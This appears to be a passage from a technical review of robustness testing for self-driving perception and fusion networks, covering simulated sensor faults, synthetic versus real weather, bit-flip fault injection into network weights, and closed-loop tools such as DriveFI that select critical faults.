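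The fog levels in Foggy Cityscapes correspond to visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, using the common rule that visibility is about 3/β. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 300, 150 and 50 metres, so its middle level roughly matches the densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes. Hendrycks and Dietterich's fog is drawn by an algorithm that puts random clouds over the picture without regard to distance, so nobody can translate "severity 3" into a visibility limit in an operational design domain.

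Hao and colleagues simulate snowfall of 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour, using a simulator that treats flakes as opaque spheres and models reflection from wet surfaces. They apply matching corruptions to the image and the point cloud. This is important for fusion networks because real fog and snow affect both sensors at once.

### Lidar faults, lost frames and disagreeing sensors

The simplest lidar fault deletes points at random. Kumar and colleagues start with N points and keep

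N_retained = N × (1 − r)

where the dropout ratio r is the severity. At r = 0.9, a nearby car with 500 points keeps about 50, which may be plenty, while a distant pedestrian with 10 keeps one. They intend this to imitate fog, storm and rain. In real fog, however, a lidar loses distant returns first, whereas random deletion thins near and far objects by the same proportion.

Other studies add false points to the lidar data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) scatters them through the scene, from 0.1% extra at the light level to 50% at the heavy level. The table lists the levels Hao and colleagues chose for the remaining faults.

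| Fault | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras out of action, of 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of losing a camera frame | 2/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| Lidar beams removed, of 32 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Rotation between camera and lidar, and chance of it | 1°, 20% | 2°, 40% | 3°, 60% |
| Chance that a sensor's data freeze | 20% | 40% | 60% |

A 3° rotation shifts an object 50 metres away by 2.6 metres, more than the width of a car, so the fusion network receives a pedestrian's image features in one place and lidar points in another. A knocked sensor bracket misaligns every frame until it is repaired, while the benchmark misaligns at most 60% of the data. The benchmark's average therefore includes many correctly aligned frames and probably understates the effect of a permanent shift.

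When a sensor's data freeze, they fall out of sync with data from the other sensors. Labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, and a car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres in that time. Hao and colleagues found that detectors coped with levels 1 and 2 but performed much worse at level 3. Their tests only removed the lost frames from the input. On a real onboard computer, a missing frame can also disrupt the timing of the programs waiting for it.

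### What fusion networks lose

Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion, a network that converts camera images and lidar points separately into bird's-eye-view grids and then merges them. They used the nuScenes validation data and did not retrain the network. These are the mAP scores:

| Sensors in use | Damage | Clean | Damaged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Moderate soiling | 35.6 | 20.9 | 41.3% |
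| Lidar | Heavy dropout | 64.7 | 34.1 | 47.3% |
| Both | Cameras soiled | 68.5 | 65.7 | 4.1% |
| Both | Lidar dropout | 68.5 | 50.1 | 26.8% |

The third row is weak evidence that fusion protects against dirt, because on clean data the cameras add only 3.8 points to what lidar achieves alone, which leaves little for dirt to take away. The last row is stronger evidence for fusion. With most of the lidar data gone, the fused network scored 16 points more than damaged lidar alone and 14.5 more than clean cameras alone. The two kinds of damage are hard to compare, because no common scale relates a moderately dirty lens to a heavily thinned point cloud.

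The experiment damages one sensor type at a time, but Hao and colleagues also combined faults. They tested six fusion detectors on nuScenes under 16 corruptions at the three levels, using the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with the accuracy of each box's position, size, heading and speed. Averaged over all corruptions, the detectors retained between 54.9% (BEVFusion) and 67.2% (CMT) of their clean scores. Losing cameras, frames or some lidar echoes alone had little effect, but losing cameras and echoes together did substantial harm. Removing lidar beams was among the worst faults, even with the cameras intact.

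A high score on clean data did not guarantee a high score on degraded data. IS-Fusion had the highest clean score, 74.0, but retained 62.1% of it under faults, an average of 46. CMT scored 72.9 on clean data and 49 under faults, so choosing between the two by clean score would have selected the model that does worse under faults.

Hao and colleagues also tested four networks that draw a map of lane markings, road edges and crossings. Snow was the worst single fault for these networks, reducing mAP from 62–74 to 19–24, probably because it hides the road surface while most cars and people rise above it. A planner that received accurate bounding boxes but an almost empty map would still have trouble planning a path.

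The more recent *MambaFusion* (2026) tests a fusion detector of the same name on nuScenes-C, another corrupted version of nuScenes with 20 corruption types, and compares it with an earlier network, RoboFusion. Both keep around nine tenths of their clean scores on average, compared with 55 to 67% in the study by Hao and colleagues. The gap can't be attributed to better networks alone, because the corruptions, severities and scores all differ. MambaFusion has a higher clean mAP than RoboFusion, 74.9 against 69.9, but scores lower in snow, 65.2 against 67.1, so its higher average doesn't help a developer whose operational design domain includes snow.

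The same term can describe different damage to lidar data. Hao and colleagues found that incomplete echoes had little effect at a "drop ratio" of up to 95%, whereas Kumar and colleagues found a 27% loss from heavy random dropout. Hao and colleagues' ratio applies only to some of the scan's echoes.

A lidar can also fail entirely. In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), UniBEV was the network most robust to this failure. It reached an mAP of 0.35 from cameras alone, about the same as the camera-only network of Kumar and colleagues, while the best score with both sensors was 0.67. At an mAP of 0.35, a camera-only backup mode would need much lower speeds, or it should stop the car.

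Many of these papers test a new network that they also introduce, and the choice of faults can favour it. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) openly selects eight corruptions that match the failures its method is designed to correct. This is a fair check of whether the method works, but it reveals little about which faults remain. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) guards against this better by training on clean data and testing on corruptions the network has not seen, including heavy fog, snow and motion blur on both sensors at once.

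### Synthetic and real bad weather

Kumar and colleagues simulate dirt and fog because nuScenes contains too few severe real cases. Most studies rely on simulation for the same reason, which raises the question of whether networks that do well in synthetic fog also do well in real fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or person to every pixel. They scored networks trained on Cityscapes on two sets of images: Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and ACDC, which contains similar street scenes photographed in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

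| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall and that researchers need not go out to photograph bad weather. With a correlation of 0.349, synthetic fog accounts for about 12% of the variation in networks' performance in real fog, and a picture of frost laid over the image accounts for more. The poor match for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

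Part of the overall agreement may also arise because a network that does better on clean images tends to do better on every kind of corrupted image, as Hendrycks and Dietterich found for classifiers. Two bad-weather tests could then agree even if they didn't resemble each other. Comparing each network's drop in performance relative to its clean score would help to separate this effect from a real resemblance between the tests. The correlation also reflects how the tests rank networks, not how far performance drops. A safety case needs the size of the drop because it has to state how many pedestrians the detector misses in fog.

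The loss in detection score appears to differ greatly between real and synthetic degradation. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on clear-weather images from BDD100k, a collection of driving videos, and tested it on real images from the same collection. It retained 99.3% of its score in rain and 84.9% in snow. A version trained on daytime images retained 71.7% at night. The equivalent figure for synthetic corruptions on Cityscapes was 33.4%. These results don't show that the synthetic tests are too harsh, because the datasets differ and, as Michaelis and colleagues note, many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. They also found that adding repainted training images helped in all these tests, real and synthetic, so synthetic tests can at least indicate whether a remedy is worth trying.

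Adjusting the severity levels to real weather is one way to bring the two closer. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measures two visual statistics for rain and two for snow in real photographs. It accepts a synthetic level only if that level's statistics fall within the middle 80% of the real range. As the paper points out, this checks appearance, not whether the ranking of networks carries over to real weather. The comparisons by Agnihotri and colleagues and by Michaelis and colleagues also use only camera images, so they don't support using synthetic fog or snow in lidar data.

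### Does a lower score matter for driving?

Like a miss rate, AP does not measure whether the missed objects mattered for driving. Nascimento and colleagues also object that corruption benchmarks are usually isolated from the rest of the driving system and do not show how corrupted data affects planning and control.

Ceccarelli and Secci fed their camera failures to both detectors and a simulated car, which allows a rare comparison. The car drove in CARLA with a network that turns one front-camera image and the current speed into five waypoints. They ran 150 drives without faults and 150 with each of 17 failures, 2,700 in total, and stopped each drive at the first collision.

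A single dead pixel and faint banding had little effect on either the detectors or the driving, with 5 and 6 collisions respectively, against 4 in the fault-free runs. Most of the scratched-lens overlays also had little effect on the detectors, lowering average AP by 1 to 6 points for boxes in the image, yet a broken lens was among the worst failures for driving, along with blur, noise, condensation and a completely black image. The comparison is weak because the driving test used a single overlay and a different network. Its images were also much smaller, at 384 × 160 pixels, so a 12-pixel blur removes more of the scene. That may be why blur and noise did so much harm even though the driving network had been trained on blurred and noisy images.

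Most collisions happened on turns, where the network could no longer work out a proper path from the damaged image. The car usually avoided the vehicle in front. AP for cars doesn't measure whether the network can find a path, so it can miss a serious driving problem or make harmless image damage look serious. Some drives succeeded even with a black image, in which a detector can find nothing, because the road was straight and nothing stood in the way.

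## Offline experiments with bit flips in a network's weights and computations

A fault in the onboard computer can corrupt a network's output even when every input image is clean, because it changes a stored weight or an intermediate result. Testers can study such faults offline, as they can input problems such as dirt, fog and lost frames.

### How bits flip and what memory repairs

A memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) lists neutrons from cosmic radiation, alpha particles from radioactive isotopes and electromagnetic leakage as causes of flipped bits. Running a chip at low voltage to save power also makes flips more likely. Engineers call a flipped bit a soft error because the stored value is wrong but the cell still works.

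Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits beside the data, typically 8 for every 64. The common version can repair one flipped bit and detect, but not repair, two. Three flips can escape detection. A double flip stops the program, as Schmedding, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aspis*, and stopping is itself hazardous in a moving car. They cite field data on DDR4, a widely used generation of memory chips, in which multi-bit faults were about as common as single-bit ones. Stronger codes can repair several flips, but they consider the overhead prohibitive. Geissler and colleagues note that designers often protect only selected blocks of memory.

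Many studies therefore flip two bits in the same weight. Error-correcting memory would detect the double flip and halt the program, but the experimenters let the damaged network keep running. Their results apply to memory without error correction, where single flips would also get through, or to a system that keeps driving after detecting the error. If error correction works as designed, a triple flip is a better model of silent data corruption.

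### Stored weights and passing computations

The car's computer loads the weights into memory once and reads them again for every frame. A transient fault that flips a bit in a weight therefore acts like a permanent fault, because the weight stays wrong until the computer reloads the network. At 20 frames per second, the network processes 12,000 frames with the wrong weight in ten minutes.

An intermediate result exists only while the network processes one image, so a flip there usually corrupts one frame at most. An error could last longer in a network with memory. For example, Supercombo, the network in the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot, takes a record of its earlier state as an input, and an error could carry over to later frames through that record.

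Geissler and colleagues built this difference into their experiments. They kept each of 500 weight faults in place for 1,000 images, but drew a new computation fault for every image, 100,000 faults in all. The weight experiments produced five times as many results, but from far fewer faults, and the 1,000 results from each fault are not independent tests of what a bit flip does.

### Why position matters more than number

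A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a whole number m. For ordinary values,

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23)

For the weight 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, so the weight becomes 2^127.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
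|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Flipping all 23 fraction bits would still leave the weight just below 1.0, so this changes the weight less than flipping only the top exponent bit.

Trained weights are mostly close to zero, so their exponent bits follow a very regular pattern. Geissler and colleagues found that the top exponent bit was always 0 in the networks they studied, while the next three were almost always 1. Flipping one of those three shrinks the weight, and losing one weight among millions barely affects the network's output. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, flips in the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of the silent corruptions from weight faults and 96.1% of those from faults in the computations, while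 flips in the fraction bits caused none.

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024), Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues compared different numbers of bit flips in LBC, a research network that steers a simulated car. Single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single flips in the fraction. The chance of hitting the exponent's top bit may explain this order. It is 1 in 8 for a single flip confined to the exponent, 3 in 32 for three flips spread at random over 32 bits, and 2 in 32 for two.

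The effect of a flip also depends on the number format. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768. In an 8-bit fixed-point format with a sign bit, two bits before the point and five after it, no single flip can change a weight by more than 4. A corruption rate measured with 32-bit weights may therefore not hold for the compressed version of the network in the car. Smaller formats do not remove the problem, though. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found damaging flips in a 16-bit version of OpenPilot's network.

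### Running a campaign

The tester first chooses a fault site, which is a layer, a weight or intermediate value in that layer, and a bit. For a fault in a computation, the tester also chooses when it occurs. An injector then flips the bit. After comparing the outputs with those of the golden run, the tester restores the original network so that faults don't accumulate.

*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) gives a formal version of the injection:

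Ŵ = f(b(W) ⊕ M)

Here b turns the weight W into its bits, M is a mask with a 1 for every bit to flip, ⊕ flips those bits, and f turns the result back into a number. Each bit flips independently with a fixed probability, the bit error rate. Supercombo's convolution layers hold about 186 million weight bits, so a rate of 10^−8 flips about two of them on average and a rate of 10^−5 flips nearly 1,900. The higher rate might suit memory running at too low a voltage, but it is a poor model of the effect of a stray neutron.

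Four widely used injectors make the change at different levels:

| Tool | Where it works | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorchFI | Networks written in PyTorch | Weights and layer outputs |
| TensorFI | Networks written in TensorFlow | Outputs of operations and, in its second version, weights |
| LLFI | The compiler's intermediate code | Instruction results in ordinary programs, such as a tracker or planner written in C++ |
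| NVBitFI | Machine instructions on Nvidia graphics processors | Instruction results, even without the source code |

PyTorchFI and TensorFI are convenient for studying a network, but they alter its numbers, not the program that runs it. A flipped bit in a memory address can crash the program, and injectors at this level never produce such a flip. Both Geissler and colleagues and Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, based their injectors on PyTorchFI, so their experiments provide little information about crashes. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead injected faults into the processor's state. Of these injections, 7.35% ended in a crash or a hang, and 1.93% silently corrupted a driving command.

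All four tools imitate hardware faults in software. Testers can also inject faults into prototypes built on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) or into finished chips, but according to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), fault rates from FPGAs do not carry over directly to finished accelerator chips.

### Sorting the outcomes

Testers class some faults as masked and others as silent corruptions. The rest make the program crash or hang, or produce an obviously invalid result, such as infinity or "not a number". Geissler and colleagues count invalid results separately because software can easily check for them and switch to a fallback. Single flips rarely produced invalid results, and the frequency differed slightly between ordinary and graphics processors, even for the same network. This is a reason to run the tests on the type of processor the car will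 use.

Whether a fault counts as masked or as a corruption depends on the tester's definition. Geissler and colleagues count a corruption only when a correct classification becomes incorrect. Hegde and colleagues count any change in a driving measure, such as the estimated distance from the lane centre, so a shift of a millimetre would count. For a pedestrian detector, the tester has to decide whether a box that moves by one pixel counts as a corruption.

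### Measured corruption rates

Hegde and colleagues tested YOLOP, a network that detects objects, drivable road and lane lines in one pass. They flipped the most significant bit of every weight, about 7.94 million flips, and ran each damaged network on selected frames from nine simulated road scenarios.

| Network | Faults injected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOP (Hegde and colleagues) | Most significant bit of each weight, about 7.94 million flips | About 0.2 to 0.9% critical for lane keeping |
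| ResNet-50, 32-bit (Geissler and colleagues) | 500 weight faults, 1,000 images each | 1.8% silent corruption |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit (Geissler and colleagues) | 100,000 faults in computations, one image each | 1.3% silent corruption |

The rates are not directly comparable. "Most significant bit" can mean the sign bit, which comes first in a floating-point number, or the top exponent bit, which is how Geissler and colleagues use the term. Flipping one has a very different effect from flipping the other, as the example of 0.5 shows. The rate also depends on which bits can be flipped. Geissler and colleagues generally flipped only the sign and exponent bits to save time. If flipping fraction bits never causes a corruption, drawing from those nine bits alone gives a rate 3.6 times as high as drawing from all 32.

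In YOLOP, every fault in layers 15 to 33 was masked. Hegde and colleagues explain that the network uses some of these layers mainly to detect objects and drivable road, not to find lane lines. The result therefore does not show that the layers are safe to leave unprotected, because a flip there might remove a pedestrian from the object list without affecting lane keeping.

The size of the error also depended heavily on the choice of images. The largest error in the estimated lane centre was 4 centimetres on a straight road, 50 centimetres on a winding one and 1.3 metres when another vehicle moved into the lane. A campaign that used only frames from the straight road would have found almost no errors large enough to matter.

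All these figures are conditional on a flip having occurred. To estimate the risk per hour of driving, an engineer also needs the rate of flips in the car's own memory and processor, and injection cannot measure that rate.

### Narrowing the search

Flipping one bit per weight took Hegde and colleagues about 735 hours of single-core computing time per scenario, or a third of a second per flip. Testing every bit of each 32-bit weight would take 32 times as long, and testing double flips is infeasible.

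Zhao and colleagues put the number of possible double flips in a production driver-assistance system at over 53 billion. They cite Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, but Schmedding and colleagues give 5.77 billion for Supercombo and 21.1 billion for LBC. Both figures equal the number of weights times 32 times 31, which counts each pair of bits twice, once in each order. The order doesn't affect the result, so Supercombo has about 2.9 billion distinct double flips. Testing them all at a third of a second each would take about 30 years. This count assumes that both flips fall in the same weight. If they can fall anywhere in Supercombo's convolution layers, there are about 1.7 × 10^16 double flips.

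Testers can instead rank the weights and inject faults into the most important ones. Schmedding and colleagues use the score

I(w) = (g × w)²

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight w changes. Setting the weight to zero would change the error by roughly g × w, and squaring removes the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.000025, while a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.0036. The smaller weight matters more, so ranking by size alone would put the two in the wrong order. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, using a different measure of importance. Flips in the weights it ranked highest reduced accuracy more than flips in the largest weights.

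The score is an imperfect guide to bit flips because it estimates the effect of removing a weight, whereas flipping the top exponent bit makes the weight enormous. A weight of 0.00001 scores close to zero unless its gradient is huge, but that flip turns it into about 3 × 10^33. The ranking also depends on the images used to calculate the gradients. Schmedding and colleagues used recorded driving from a dataset of commutes, so weights that matter mainly in rare scenes may rank too low.

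Developers can use the same kind of ranking to decide what to protect. The software in *Aspis* stores redundant data only for the most critical weights, which takes less memory and time than keeping three copies of the whole network.

### Range checks on activations

The most harmful flips produce extremely large numbers, so a range check can catch many of them. Developers run the undamaged network on many images, record the smallest and largest activation (intermediate output) in each layer, and insert a check that reacts to anything outside this range. Geissler and colleagues used about 143,000 training images. The upper limits in ResNet-50 were between 1 and 45, depending on the layer.

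Testers inject faults to measure how many corruptions a safety mechanism such as a range check misses and how often it reacts to harmless ones. For weight faults in ResNet-50, Geissler and colleagues found that more than 99% of silent corruptions triggered the check. When a fault triggered the check and the network still produced a classification, the classification was wrong in 99.7% of cases. This share was 98.0% for faults in the computations, and lower in the other two networks, where more of the out-of-range values were harmless.

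When the check finds an out-of-range value, the system can stop and recompute, or repair the value and continue. The Ranger method replaces the value with the nearest limit. Another method sets it to zero, on the reasoning that no signal may be better than a false maximum. Geissler and colleagues also tried rescaling large values back into the normal range to preserve some of the differences between them.

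Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger to LBC and compared four damaged versions of the network in simulated drives:

| Damaged layer | Accidents without Ranger | Accidents with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

Layers 37 and 38 are at the end of the network, so hardly any later processing could dilute the repaired value. That value is the layer's limit, which is normal for the layer but can still put a waypoint in the wrong place. Four damaged networks are too few to estimate how often Ranger works, but they show that a single success rate for the whole network would not show where it fails.

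The check cannot catch errors that stay within the normal range, as many sign flips do. It may also help less with fixed-point weights, whose format already prevents extreme values. Schmedding and colleagues set Ranger's limits in cloudy weather, and it still reduced the harm from faults in rain and at sunset. But an undamaged network may produce larger activations in conditions that the developers did not sample, and Ranger would then alter correct values. Testers can look for this by running the protected network on foggy, dark or soiled images without bit flips.

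## Closed-loop simulation of computing and data faults: random against guided injection

Offline experiments show how often a bit flip changes a network's output, but not whether the car then hits something. The next frame may replace the wrong value, a filter may smooth it away, or the road may be empty. A closed-loop simulation captures these effects, but it is slow. Hegde and colleagues needed about a third of a second to test one flip offline, whereas a simulated drive in several of the studies below took between four and ten minutes. Testers can run only a few thousand such drives, so they have to choose which faults to inject. They can choose at random, or use an analysis, a statistical model or a search to pick faults likely to do harm.

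### AVFI and Kayotee

In the AVFI experiments, Jha and colleagues tested a network that had learned to drive by imitation and received images from a single forward-facing camera. Faults in the images reduced the share of missions the car completed, increased its traffic violations per kilometre, and made both figures vary more between drives. These results were preliminary and published as charts. A car with one camera also has little other information to use when that camera fails.

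Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Kayotee*, object that systems with so few sensors do not represent a production vehicle. They connected their own tool, Kayotee, to a driving system built by Nvidia, which has separate modules for sensor fusion, perception, localisation and planning. Kayotee injects errors at three levels:

- In the graphics processor, it flips one or two bits in the result of an instruction.
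- In the software, it changes a module's output, for example by scaling a value, fixing it at its maximum or deleting an object.
- At the end of the chain, it corrupts the steering, throttle or brake command.

Comparing the levels shows where errors disappear. If bit flips in the processor rarely change the object list, the processor and the perception software mask them. If a wrong throttle command rarely brings the car too close to another vehicle, the car's motion and the surrounding traffic mask the error.

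Even two fault-free drives differ slightly in a closed loop, so a single golden run is not enough. Jha and colleagues record several and count a value as wrong only if it lies outside their range. They then sort the faulty runs by how far the error got: a crash or hang of the program, silent data corruption, a wrong driving command, a breach of the safety envelope, or an accident. A breach occurs when the car is closer to the point of collision than its stopping distance, which has three parts:

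D_s = D_p + D_r + D_b

D_p is the distance the car covers before the driver or computer recognises the hazard, D_r the distance from then until the brakes engage, and D_b the braking distance. At 55 mph, braking takes at least 64 metres. An alert human needs about 1.75 seconds to recognise the hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to brake, which adds 61 to 68 metres. A computer that processes 10 frames per second needs at most 0.1 seconds to recognise the hazard in ideal conditions, during which the car travels 2.5 metres. If a fault hides the hazard for ten more frames, the car travels another 25 metres before it reacts.

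Nvidia's system is proprietary, so the Kayotee paper describes the method and omits the results.

### Faults timed by a hazard analysis

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested whether choosing injection moments by hazard analysis works better than choosing them at random. They injected faults into OpenPilot 0.4.2, which keeps a distance from the vehicle in front and steers within the lane while a human supervises. They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify the situations in which each of the system's control actions would be dangerous. Accelerating is dangerous, for example, when the car is less than two or three seconds behind the vehicle in front and closing in. When such a situation occurs, the injector corrupts the radar, camera or car-sensor data.

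In every drive, the car approached a slower or braking vehicle at 60 mph. A hazard meant that the car came too close, stopped for no reason or left its lane.

| | Guided timing | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Drives in which the fault became active | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Drives with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per active fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per drive | 23.3% | 29.0% |
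| Share of hazards without any alert | 30.5% | 53.7% |

Rubaiyat and colleagues compare hazards per active fault and conclude that guided timing is somewhat better, though they ask for more experiments. But random timing found more hazards per drive. The dangerous situation never arose in about a third of the guided drives, and those drives took just as long to simulate.

The two campaigns also differed in fault duration. A random fault lasted until the end of the drive, while a guided fault ended as soon as the dangerous situation did. When the injector hid the lead vehicle from the radar, 32.5% of the random faults caused a hazard, compared with 8.3% of the active guided ones, perhaps because the longer fault gave the car more time to close the gap. Because the campaigns differed in both timing and duration, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

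Rubaiyat and colleagues falsified the camera's estimate of the distance to the lead vehicle in 980 random injections. None caused a hazard, because the cruise control relied mainly on radar. For the same reason, a correct camera estimate did not prevent collisions when the radar data were wrong, so having two distance sensors gave the cruise control little redundancy.

The lane-keeping results are weaker evidence about OpenPilot because the experimenters substituted their own lane detector for its vision software, which was not public. They fed the detector recorded video frames, shifted sideways to imitate steering. Simulated rain caused hazards in 92.9% of the active guided injections and fog in none, but these figures apply to the substitute detector.

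### A safety margin for every frame

DriveFI, the tool behind the processor injections mentioned in the previous section, also looks for dangerous moments, but calculates them from the car's motion. Jha and colleagues used it on Nvidia's DriveAV and on Apollo 3.0, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They define the safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel before it hits anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at the highest comfortable deceleration. They calculate δ forwards and sideways, treating the lane boundaries as objects, and call the car safe when both values are above zero.

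For a car driving straight at speed v with deceleration a, the stopping distance d_stop is v²/2a. At 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) and 5 m/s², that is 112 metres. If the nearest object is 114 metres away, the margin δ is 2 metres, and a speed increase of 0.3 m/s reduces it to zero. If the margin were 20 metres, the speed would have to rise by 3 m/s to do the same.

Jha and colleagues give an example of this kind. Another car changes lanes into the gap ahead, and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. The injector then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. A critical fault f is one that turns a safe situation into an unsafe one:

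F_crit = { f : δ > 0 and δ_do(f) ≤ 0 }

The term do(f) means that the tester forces the fault on the system, and δ_do(f) is the predicted margin afterwards. The condition δ > 0 excludes situations that were already unsafe without the fault.

A car with a margin below zero may still avoid a crash by braking harder than is comfortable. In the simulations, Jha and colleagues therefore counted a hazard only if the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

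### Predicting the effect of a fault

Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of fault, each of which changes one module output for one camera frame. A fault may set the throttle to its maximum, delete an obstacle, or double or halve a speed. The researchers avoided larger changes to unbounded values such as speed because the driving system might detect them as errors. An Apollo scenario has 2,400 frames, which gives 98,400 possible faults. At 9 minutes per drive, testing them all would take 615 days.

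They used a Bayesian network to narrow the list. Despite the name, this is not a neural network but a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The engineer links variables wherever data flow between them, for example from the planned throttle to the actual throttle and then to the speed, and repeats the graph for three consecutive time steps.
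2. An algorithm estimates the strength of each link from simulated drives with and without random faults. It treats each variable as a weighted sum of its inputs plus normally distributed noise.
3. The simulator runs each scenario once without a fault and records all the variables.
4. For every frame and fault type, the program sets the corrupted variable to its faulty value and cuts the links from its usual causes. It then calculates the most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later.
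5. From these values it calculates the new stopping distance and δ, and selects the fault if δ is zero or less.
6. The simulator runs only the selected faults.

The program has to cut the links because a high throttle usually goes with an open road in normal driving, so a model that learned only this correlation might predict that a high throttle is safe. Once the program cuts the link, the road ahead stays as recorded and only the throttle changes.

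Weighted sums approximate a planner only crudely, because a planner may switch abruptly from following a car to emergency braking. The simulation in the last step exposes any fault that the network wrongly selected, but it misses critical faults that the network overlooked, because it runs only the selected faults.

### What DriveFI found

The Bayesian network selected 561 faults in less than 4 hours. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, almost always a collision with a pedestrian. The critical faults came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames in three city scenarios. In one scenario, where no other vehicle was in the car's lane, the network found no critical faults.

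Many of the critical moments came when a pedestrian first entered the car's model of its surroundings and the selected fault deleted or misclassified the pedestrian. Others came when the car began to brake and the fault made it accelerate. On bends, faults that removed the lane markings were dangerous if the car had no vehicle ahead to follow. Of the critical faults, 24% were in the throttle, 18% in the input to the speed controller and 15% in the class of an obstacle after sensor fusion. The network never selected 56% of the fault types, including those that change only the camera's classification of an object.

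No vehicle followed the car in any scenario, so a false emergency stop could not cause a rear-end collision. The ranking therefore probably understates the danger of brake faults.

Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold saving in time, which is 615 days divided by 4 hours. But the 615 days cover only one scenario, while the 561 faults come from three, which would take 1,845 days to test completely. The 4 hours, however, leave out about 54 hours of simulating the selected faults. With both corrections, the factor is about 760. It falls further if the drives that supplied the training data are included. These drives alone took 5 to 13 days if each of the 41 fault types needed 20 to 50 random injections at 9 minutes each, as the description of the training suggests.

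### Why random faults did so little

About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazard. This bounds the hazard rate only for the faults and scenes sampled. On DriveAV, Jha and colleagues flipped random bits in the graphics processor during 2,400 drives. About 46 of these flips changed a driving command, and the car recovered every time.

They attribute this masking partly to how often the system recomputes its outputs. Production systems do so 60 to 100 times per second, so a wrong result usually lasts only 10 to 17 milliseconds. Filters reduce its effect further. A Kalman filter, for example, combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, so one bad frame does not make a pedestrian vanish, and the controller smooths sudden changes in throttle or steering. Brief errors are also harmless in most scenes. On an empty road, even a clearly wrong command has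 no consequence if the next one is right.

The car can also recover after an error has taken effect. In one drive, DriveFI corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, and DriveAV then braked back to its normal speed. In another drive, the same fault came too late for the car to stop. Apollo reached an unsafe state after only 20 corrupted frames, about 2.7 seconds at the study's 7.5 frames per second.

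DriveAV had some protection from a separate network that detects drivable space, which Apollo lacked. When the injector deleted obstacles or lane markings from DriveAV's perception, this network still detected where the road was blocked. In Apollo, faults in the lane type took the car outside the range of its golden runs in 43% of drives, and faults in the obstacle class did so in 10%.

Jha and colleagues report that 0.02% of the flips caused an object to be misclassified, and that 2% of these errors lasted for more than one frame. Since 0.02% of 2,400 drives is less than one drive, the percentages must refer to something else, such as individual objects or frames. Because the unit is unclear, the percentages give little basis for saying how well perception masks bit flips.

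The frame rate probably affects the results for single faults too. If a corrupted throttle command adds 3 m/s² of acceleration for one frame, the car gains 0.4 m/s at 7.5 frames per second but only 0.03 m/s at 100. Some faults that were critical in the simulation might therefore be harmless in a car with a faster computer.

### Random flips and chosen extremes

The contrast between 5,000 random injections without a hazard and 460 hazards from 561 selected faults looks decisive, but it mixes several differences:

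| Campaign | System | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit flip in the graphics processor | DriveAV, motorway | None in 2,400 drives |
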